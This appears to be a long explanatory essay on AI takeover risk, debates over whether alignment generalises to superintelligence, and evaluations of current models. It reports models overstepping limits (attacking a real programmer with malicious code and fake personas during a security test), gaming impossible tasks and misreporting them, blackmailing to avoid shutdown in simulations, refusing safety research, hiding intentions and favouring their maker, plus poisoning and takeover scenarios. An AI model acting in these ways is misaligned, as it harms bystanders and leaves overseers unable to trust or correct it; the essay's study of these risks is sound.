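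An AI might have modest wants and leave most of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. So abundance offers less protection when there are many AIs, because a hundred with modest wants don't preserve Earth's sunlight if one wants all of the Sun's energy, unless the others stop it.

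A LessWrong commenter thought Arnault was the wrong comparison, because people would only be asking to keep something they already had. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that made $170 billion. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. The commenter expected the real Arnault to agree. He probably would, because as a human being he would feel bad about refusing, but an indifferent AI wouldn't feel bad.

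### A very small amount of kindness

Christiano's main reply to Soares was that nobody should be so sure an AI would be completely indifferent. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be the delay from keeping Earth habitable while the AI's industry grew, which he put at more like a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences form as messily as people's do, it would not be surprising if it cared slightly about the civilisation that made it.

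When sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources, small dislikes matter as much as small likes. One LessWrong commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of the human taste for power over others, or for watching enemies suffer. Another pointed out that an AI might care enough to pay a dollar for your life, but not enough to move you to a space habitat when it took Earth apart. Soares thinks it fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expects it to prefer an improved copy to the originals. Christiano's figures are strong evidence that mercy would take few resources, but not that an AI would want to be merciful in a way people would recognise.

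Even an indifferent AI might spare people if it suspected that someone stronger would reward it for doing so. It could be living in a simulation whose makers wanted to see how it treated its creators, or it might one day meet aliens who cared about that. Sparing people would take so few of its resources that a small chance of a large reward could be enough. But Soares thinks such an AI might just store people's brain states and sell them to the aliens later, which most people would not consider being spared.

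In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AIs which had seized power would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and that there is about a 20% chance a small motive wouldn't be enough. After also accounting for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that actively wanted people dead, he expects about half of the people now living to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. One reader who found his reasoning sensible put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects that people would fight back rather than die passively as industry spread, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

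If there are many AIs, at least one is more likely to care about people, and it might protect them or bargain with the others to leave them alone. But the AIs might also be racing or fighting one another. An AI at war could lose everything by waiting a month, a delay that would hardly matter to a single AI that rules everything. Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover is a war of this kind, in which AIs grab resources from humans to beat each other.

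## What tests of present models show about their motives

Language models are the only widely capable AIs whose motives anyone can test. Finding out what a model can do is fairly simple, because you can give it a problem and see whether it solves it. Finding out what it will do when it has a chance to misbehave is much harder, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says of its own work. Most such tests put a model in an invented situation and observe what it does, but in July 2026 AISI accidentally got evidence from a real one.

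### An attack nobody asked for

AISI, a government body, tested how well seven models could break into computer networks. In each run, the testers told a model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and let the models use the internet to download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

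In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that its target got software from a public project, so it submitted malicious code to the project and invented people to press the maintainer, a real programmer, to accept it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that when reviewers objected, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious part back. It kept going until the run reached its length limit. The maintainer never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

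Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. AISI admits that its set-up contributed in other ways too. Faulty instructions ruled out the intended solution in some runs, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But models also went out of bounds in some runs where they had adequate instructions. Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. In the other nine, its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

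The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. It said so while it worked, and called the people it was attacking "personas".

### Replaying the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator inventing the replies so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

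Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds once about four pieces of evidence had been added. It still attacked in every sample with all 16 added. If it had been mistaken about who was real, the attacks should have become rarer as the evidence grew.

When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, so the order affected its behavior far more than the information that its victim was a person. Three attacks against a direct order are still alarming, although people would normally put such an order in the original instructions, where a model might be more likely to obey it.

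The model had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad inference. Every clearly bad inference they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

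Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The other six often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about this harm. Asking a model what it would do, as Thorstad asked GPT-4o about curing cancer, is therefore a poor way to find out.

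### Too keen to finish the task

Anthropic had already made a mistake of this kind. In July it disclosed that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security exercises meant to have no internet connection. It said Claude had apparently believed the systems were simulated. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own account of their beliefs.

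Mythos 5 was also responsible for the most serious of these incidents. When Anthropic's researchers showed other copies of the model the same computer outputs without the work that led up to them, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly, but tended to misread it when a correct reading would have meant stopping. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

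The other models involved behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was a permitted target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised its targets were real, though it continued in most reruns. Even Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, but it didn't stop in AISI's replays, so researchers can't yet say what reliably stops it.

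Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, but no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did look for accounts and money it had no right to, but only to complete the exercise, which makes this a small case of instrumental convergence. The best explanation of these incidents is that present models give too much weight to finishing the task and too little to whether people get hurt, though stronger models may differ.

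Behaviour can't prove that a model has no secret goal, because a model with one might also work hard at its tasks to seem useful. But a model carefully hiding its intentions would probably not have harassed a stranger in public for a test score.

### Cheating and favouritism

Less dramatic misconduct is more common. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). These are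 cases that somebody noticed, so they don't show how often Claude does such things.

Some tests give a model a programming problem with no honest solution and measure how often it rigs the result instead of admitting that the problem can't be solved. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published with the model in late 2025, reported a rate of 35%, even though the instructions asked the model to say if the task was infeasible. Companies have released several generations of models since, so this is no longer a good estimate of the current rate, but models still cheat. In July 2026 AISI tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked.

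Cheating on an impossible task is easy to recognise because an honest model must fail. But such a test can't measure how often a model cheats on tasks that have an honest solution, and that rate may be much lower.

Some faults are hard to see in any single answer. In a summer 2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, described one he calls "value leakage." His team asked Claude how likely it was that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave a lower probability if the user said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if the company was Google or OpenAI.

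Claude seems to have favoured its own maker without telling the user, whereas an ordinary flatterer would have reassured all three investors. This might be something like loyalty, or an association learned from text in which company representatives speak well of their employer. Either way, someone who wanted an objective forecast got a biased one, and could have noticed only by asking again with a different company.

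### How bad training spreads, and perhaps good training too

Training a model to do one narrow bad thing can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Evans's team took a well-behaved model and trained it a little further on computer code with hidden security holes. The model became deceptive, gave malicious advice about other subjects and sometimes praised the Nazis.

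His leading explanation is that a language model plays a character. Pretraining has shown it many kinds of people, but hardly anyone who is kind and honest about everything except Python code. When it has to produce sabotaged code, it more easily becomes a generally bad character than such a strange mixture. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

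Training material that looks harmless can still make a model behave badly. In another experiment, the team trained a model on 90 facts about a person, such as his favourite soup and composer. A filter that checked each fact for harmful content would have found none, but together the facts fitted Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his political views, although none of the facts concerned politics.

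Mixing in good examples doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they contained fish or seafood, in which case they included something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, the model suggested stealing cargo from ships. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have judged it safe, because it sensibly suggested freelancing when asked only how to make money quickly.

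In all these experiments, researchers chose the bad material, so the results show what training can do, not what released models are like. Anthropic's researchers came closer to real conditions in a November 2025 paper. An experimental model learned to cheat on coding tasks from Claude's development. It then began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it hid its intentions about 70% of the time. Evans says that when asked about its goals, the model would reason that it really wanted as much reward as possible, then answer that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

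If a model generalises by taking on a character, good training should spread as well. Evans expects that training a misaligned model to behave very ethically in one narrow area would improve its behaviour in others. Anthropic has some evidence of this. Adding more alignment exercises to Claude's reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test that was not used in training.

But Evans points out that the two effects aren't equally useful to developers, because almost any bad character is a failure, while a company wants one particular kind of good character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is about 100 pages long, and a model that became "generally good" might still have values that conflict with much of it.

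### Knowing what people value

The most encouraging discovery about language models is how well they understand human morality. As recently as 2019, leading researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that this looked hard because the most impressive AIs of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about kindness. Language models learn from human writing, where kindness comes up often. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, says that pretraining yields something that "understands human values fairly innately".

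This supports Thorstad's view that such AIs are unlikely to take a badly worded goal literally. It also helps developers, because a written instruction to be harmless only works on a model that can identify harm. But Mythos 5 could describe its attack as harmful to a real person and still carried it out, so Dung's distinction between moral skill and moral motivation applies to at least one existing model.

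But models often do act on what they know. AISI also tested four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could have sabotaged safety research. It confirmed no cases of sabotage. Opus 4.5 and another Claude model did frequently refuse to help with the research, which is inconvenient for the researchers but not dishonest.

### Are newer models better, or better at spotting tests?

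In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models would act against an employer. In one simulated company, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that it would be shut down and that an executive was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post reported that blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and it now says that newer models no longer do this. This is progress, but developers have the most reason to train models for famous tests. In new simulations that Anthropic ran in the summer of 2026, models still altered records and hid a code change.

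In a newer AISI test, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges like the one in July and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read each model's written reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
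| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

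GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties. Such a model might attack if doing so were easier. The score alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that objects to attacking people.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it. OpenAI's models got worse, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's own simulation of its Mythos 5 break-in also showed Claude models improving, though by less. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

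Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved well. Anthropic credits better training, at least in part. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they realised they were being tested. The possibility of a test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of the newer Claude models. If that is why they behaved well, they might behave differently when they don't suspect a test.

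A model's suspicion that its surroundings are fake can also have the opposite effect and make it look worse than it is. If it concludes that nobody real can get hurt, it may do things that it wouldn't do to an actual person. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 said similar things while attacking a real programmer, so evaluators can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model says that nothing is real.

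Tests can also miss a problem even when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted an attack more than seven times as often, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room to continue and might otherwise have attempted more attacks. Anthropic admits that it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one.

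Rare misconduct is even harder to find. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand conversations, a test of 300 conversations has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of finding no misconduct. If a billion people each had one conversation with that model, it would misbehave towards about a million of them.

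## Whether good behaviour learned in training would last in a superintelligence

Current models mostly behave well on work that people can check. A superintelligence would do much work that nobody could check, and it would have options that no model has had before, perhaps including taking over the world. Whether it kept behaving well would depend on generalisation, which is how the behaviour a system learns in training carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on. Researchers can study generalisation in current models, but they disagree about how much the findings apply to far stronger ones.

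### A tangle of alien drives

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained to be helpful will end up wanting something else. Training scores only what an AI does, so it can't remove a want that leads to good behaviour throughout training. This is a reply to the objection, listed among the questions in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*, that training should remove the wrong wants. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart AIs with "weird alien drives" would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and that people would "die as a side effect".

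Carlsmith, who wrote a long reply to the book shortly before he joined Anthropic, sets out its argument in roughly these steps:

1. AIs made by anything like present methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best contains almost nothing that people value.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and make it the way it likes best.
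4. So a superintelligence made by present methods would take over and leave almost nothing that people value.

The main evidence that training could give an AI strange drives is what evolution did to people. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but people didn't end up wanting descendants above everything else. They want sweet and fatty food because those tastes were once a good sign of nutrition, but now they can get the same tastes from doughnuts, which have little nutritional value. They also want sex, but use condoms to avoid having children. MIRI infers that training will give an AI drives that stand in for the intended goal, and that these will stop matching the goal once the AI is clever enough to invent new ways of satisfying them.

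*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* instead compares gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, to breeding animals. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can watch for gentleness and stop breeding from the ones that bite. The analogy makes training look a little better than it is, because a breeder starts with an animal that people have known for thousands of years.

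A bigger difference, Carlsmith points out, is that evolution couldn't have made prehistoric people want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness are before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so these could become its motives, though it might still understand them without caring about them. Evolution also involved no testing of what people wanted. Offering contraceptives to Stone Age people would soon have shown that they didn't care about fitness for its own sake.

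Carlsmith also thinks pessimists weigh the evidence unevenly. Many people took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, in 2023 as a sign that alignment was hard. He thinks they should then take the scarcity of similar cases since as a sign that it is easier than they thought. The misconduct that researchers have found in models mostly has easily understood motives, such as finishing a task. Carlsmith knew of no model that had reasoned that it was an alien with no use for the human world and should therefore take over.

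Even so, he finds strange drives quite plausible. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, recorded one model's private reasoning about whether to cheat. The phrase "they parted illusions" appears repeatedly between remarks about who might be watching.

### Why a small mistake might ruin everything

According to an old argument known as the fragility of value, the best possible world by a slightly wrong standard is probably worthless by the right one. Suppose a good life needs ten things, including food, friendship and novelty, and is worthless if any one is missing. An AI that pursues only nine of them would put all its resources into those nine and create a world that is worthless to people, despite getting their values 90% right. If the ten things mattered equally and simply added up, the same mistake would lose at most a tenth of the value. So the argument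 depends on how human values combine as well as on how hard the AI optimizes.

Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning would apply between people, since no two people have exactly the same values, and even to one person at twenty and at sixty. Unless the argument adds some claim about how AIs differ from people, it implies that a world remade to suit your neighbour would be worthless to you, which is hard to believe. He admits that an obvious candidate is that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

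In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book doesn't rely heavily on this argument, because present methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI's goals to be roughly right in the situations it was trained on, but he expects the outcome that best satisfies them to be far outside those situations and nothing like what its makers hoped for.

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with unlimited power and slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the world, but he is less convinced that strange drives would lead it to take over in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares reason that at least one of an AI's many preferences will be insatiable, meaning that more matter and energy could always satisfy it a little better. That gives the AI a reason to take over, but an aversion to the methods or a fear of failing could outweigh one insatiable drive unless taking over is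 very easy and carries almost no risk. That is unlikely to be true for AIs only somewhat more capable than people, and Carlsmith hopes that such AIs can do most of the work of making their successors safe.

### Whether corrigibility is fragile too

An AI with imperfect values can still be safe if it is corrigible, and Carlsmith mainly argues that nobody has shown corrigibility to be as fragile as value is said to be. If corrigibility were fragile, a change in what guides an AI's choices that was too slight to show up in training or tests would probably make the AI grab power in real use. Yudkowsky and Soares expect attempts to build corrigible AI to fail, but Carlsmith thinks they mostly show that strange drives will produce strange behaviour somewhere, not that an AI will grab power in the situations it actually meets.

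Programs that recognise images are alien in this way. Adding the right faint static to a photo of a gorilla can make a program label it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. But the same programs reliably recognise cats in photos very different from the ones they learned from. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in a few odd cases. If an honest AI would be safe, this one might be too, because the odd cases may never come up or may not involve power.

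Honesty also works differently from a goal. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining sentences for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest sentence possible. She won't tell one lie today to save herself from telling five next week. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to go rogue is more like recognising a cat, which takes only a rough idea of cats, than like producing the most catlike image possible, which takes a much more exact one.

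But companies will also want AIs that pursue results for years. Suppose somebody tells an AI to make as much money as it can in ten years without lying, breaking the law or resisting shutdown. Each restriction rules out some ways of making money. If the AI won't lie, it may find a way to mislead people that doesn't quite count as lying, which researchers call the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. Any difference between honesty and what the AI learned in its place then matters a great deal, because a capable planner would look for such gaps. Making the restrictions absolute would cause a different problem, since an AI that couldn't accept any risk of breaking a rule would be too cautious to be much use.

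Carlsmith has found a gap in the book's argument, but he hasn't shown that corrigibility is robust, and he doesn't claim to have. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligences with alien motives to refuse power, and that people should try very hard to avoid having to.

### Byrnes's choice between imitation and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed along the lines of the brain, accepts nearly all the good news about language models and thinks it makes no difference. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues as follows:

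1. An AI that could run an innovative company for years or found a new science must have some way of finding actions that work, because random actions would get it nowhere.
2. Only two ways work in practice: imitating what skilled people would do, and searching for actions that lead to results the AI wants.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so it can't produce a superintelligence.
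4. An AI that searches for results is ruthless unless its designers prevent this, and nobody yet knows how to.
5. So a superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

On this view, language models are mild because they imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes expects a quite different kind of AI to replace them, but thinks the conclusion would be the same if someone turned language models into systems that search for ways to get results.

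Byrnes bases his case for ruthlessness partly on the experience of people who built AIs that plan for results in the 2010s and found that they exploited every loophole. An AI that starts from "it's good if the human is happy" may conclude that it should drug the human. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". But people also plan for results, and most of them aren't sociopaths. Byrnes explains this by saying that evolution gave people social instincts. So minds that pursue results without being ruthless are possible, but he thinks we don't know how to build one.

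Evan Hubinger of Anthropic shares some of this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers it increasingly unlikely that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model. He worries about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, because such tasks reward gathering resources and power. He had earlier given this route a 20 to 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. A reader commented on the post that the pessimists of the 2010s had expected any powerful AI to look like a ruthless optimiser, but that present AIs look more like multitudes of humans.

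Some people are reassured that companies train models on short tasks. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has suggested that a model trained on tasks lasting a week or a month won't learn to take over the world, since that would take longer. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of AISI until 2026 and now of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that this is "a completely wrong argument". A plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, including writing the plan.

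### What the new mathematics does to the choice

Byrnes's claim that imitation can't go far beyond human knowledge faced a hard test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a language for proofs that a computer can check, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude can't have copied the proof from people, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

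In February Byrnes had written that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. One of his readers objected that reinforcement learning was a growing part of how companies make them. If the new mathematics came mainly from pretraining, imitation can achieve much more than Byrnes thought. If it came mainly from reinforcement learning, language models are already becoming systems that search for ways to get results, and by his argument they should be getting more ruthless. Mythos 5's attack on a stranger to finish a task fits that prediction. Opus 5.5, a later model, fits it less well because it never attacked in the same kind of test.

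Byrnes reasonably replies that mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct and nobody gets hurt if an AI is ruthless about finding one. He is also happy to have ruthless AIs play chess or design computer chips. So the proof shows that language models can go beyond the human record, but it is little evidence of how a model would treat people if it pursued results among them.

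Byrnes also imagines a more demanding test, which is to seal millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside and open it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity was once in much the same position, and it invented language, science and industry without outside help. Byrnes thinks present models would go wrong, because they would keep some bad ideas and the errors would build up. Any reliable way of choosing which ideas to keep would have to judge them by results, and over the centuries this would dilute everything the models had learned from people.

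Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't pass this test, since people had already spent centuries building its field. But Byrnes's reader had a sharper objection, which was that people in the box would also judge ideas by results and would still have their social instincts at the end. A model that imitated people well enough might keep its human character in the same way. Byrnes answers that models can imitate someone who doesn't know a subject and someone who does, but not how a person gets from one to the other when the subject is new. He may be right about present models, but the Riemann proof makes it harder to be confident that future models will have the same limit.

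### Alignment by default

Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who gave up his AI safety job, argued in November 2025 that the problem is mostly solving itself. His reasoning runs:

1. Pretraining teaches a model what people consider good and bad.
2. Further training easily moves the model into good behaviour, where it tends to stay.
3. A well-behaved model can help to align the next one, which is only somewhat more capable.
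4. So present methods will probably be enough for superintelligence too.

He describes good behaviour as a basin. A marble that lands anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom, so developers don't have to place it exactly. Among his evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal workings. Its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, although the researchers never updated the detector to stop the model from learning to fool it. He also points to a simulated trading firm where a model made illegal trades under pressure from its managers. It almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged this. (He also relies on developers being able to fail many times and learn from it, which depends on how fast AI improves.)

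Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, saw similar progress. Some of the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied so often that he wrote a worried internal memo in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says the memo "didn't age well", because simple changes to the training data made the next models much better behaved. His team also found some training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect it was being tested. After they removed that data, the model was less suspicious and behaved better. One would expect it to behave worse if it had been behaving well only because it thought it was being tested. The trouble with Mythos 5 came later, so the improvement hasn't been steady.

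Leike adds that it would be easy to train an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. This counts against the picture of good behaviour as a basin. If one small push can make a model behave well and another can make it behave badly, the model will stay good only as long as nothing in its training pushes it the wrong way. Developers can prevent such pushes as long as they can tell which answers deserve a reward.

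A reader of Garriga-Alonso's argument gave an everyday example of what can happen otherwise. He had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document that it couldn't read. It invented some that looked like exactly what he wanted, and when he insisted on real ones, it invented more. Other readers thought ChatGPT was confused rather than lying. Either way, he discovered that the quotations were fake only because he could open the document himself.

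### When nobody can check the work

Yudkowsky and Soares, Byrnes and Garriga-Alonso could agree about nearly everything observed in present models. They disagree about how far behaviour learned where people can check it will carry over to situations where people can't. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour to break down once an AI has radically new options, because it was never the AI's goal. Byrnes expects it to last while a model mostly imitates people, and to fade as training on results becomes dominant. Garriga-Alonso expects each generation of models to pass it on to the next.

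Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read what a model writes and judge whether it is good. Most of their methods depend on this. With a superhuman model, they would be trying to improve its score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress, for reasons it doesn't fully understand. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research likewise told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

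One risk is that a model may have learned the right lesson but fail to apply it somewhere new. Irving saw this at DeepMind around 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without being racist. When his team also taught it to write poetry, it wrote very racist poems. Critics can say that Sparrow was a weak model and that stronger ones generalise better. Irving partly agrees, but says that Claude Fable recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

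The other danger is that the AI learns the wrong lesson in training, because the people or machines scoring it can't recognise good work. A Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a decent amateur, finds his own game gets worse when he plays too many weak players. Carlsmith's comparison with image recognition doesn't cover this case, because he assumes at that point that developers have rewarded the right behaviour. A program can learn to recognise cats from correctly labelled photos, but if the people labelling them couldn't tell cats from foxes, further training would only make it better at repeating their mistakes.

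Sparrow's fault was easy to correct because anyone could see it by reading the poems. When the scores are wrong, the results look fine to the people who gave the scores. Garriga-Alonso considers this the harder problem, and it gets harder as models improve.

Companies hope to solve this problem by having AIs help judge other AIs, an approach called scalable oversight. In one version, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one. Beth Barnes tested this at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems that the judge hadn't seen. Dishonest debaters found they could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake somewhere. The honest debater could tell that something was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, and the liar could then ask why nobody could point to it. Barnes had fixed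 several earlier flaws in the method, but she couldn't fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. He expects other versions of scalable oversight to have a similar weakness.

Irving describes the companies' overall plan with a thought experiment. If developers already had a perfectly good superintelligence and could send it back in time to supervise its own training, today's methods might work well. In reality, a weaker model has to supervise a stronger one. If the weaker model is close enough to good, each step may bring the next model closer, as Garriga-Alonso expects. But training may also go the other way, with each model rewarding slightly more cheating than the one before. Irving says the companies' plans "could work", but he knows of no strong argument that they will keep working all the way to superintelligence.

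Leike hopes to avoid supervising a superintelligence directly. He wants to build an AI that is about as good at alignment research as people are, and that people have reason to trust, and then let it work out how to align its successors. People could still understand its work, since alignment research is their own field. One of his readers pointed out a weakness in this plan. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes and find each other's work convincing. These mistakes could be in small judgements throughout the work, such as which results to plot and which to ignore, so people would have to check nearly everything to catch them.

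Researchers can get some evidence before a superintelligence exists. Irving suggests running small experiments that try to reproduce a problem that would otherwise appear only with superhuman models, and proving mathematically which methods of oversight would work in simplified cases. But the experiments are limited by what present models can do. Models that debate each other lose accuracy after a few turns, while people can argue for hours, so debates between present models reveal little about debates between superintelligences. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doesn't expect disagreements as basic as whether good behaviour would last to end until it is too late to change course.

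## How soon superintelligence might come, and how suddenly

If nobody can settle how a superintelligence would behave until one exists, it matters how much time is left and how much warning people will get. Those who call the problem urgent usually make four claims about this at once:

- Superintelligence will come soon, in years rather than decades.
- Takeoff will be fast, lasting weeks or months.
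- One AI, or the group that controls it, will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- The first attempt at aligning such an AI must succeed, because nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

Superintelligence could come soon, come suddenly, or give one group a decisive advantage, and each of these can be true without the others. If AI improves steadily from today's level and passes the best humans at everything in 2030, it will have come soon but not suddenly. A sudden arrival could also be decades away, if nothing much happens until 2090 and a new design then goes from ordinary to superhuman in two weeks. A dozen companies could also reach superintelligence rapidly at the same time, so that none gets ahead. And a country could gain a decisive advantage slowly, by keeping a small lead for twenty years and buying up most of the world's chips.

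The first attempt could be the only one even if no AI gains a decisive advantage. If many companies' AIs shared a flaw that no test caught, and people came to depend on them for food and defence, nobody might be able to remove them, even though none of them could rule alone. On the other hand, a company with a decisive advantage could take its time fixing its mistakes if its AI accepted correction.

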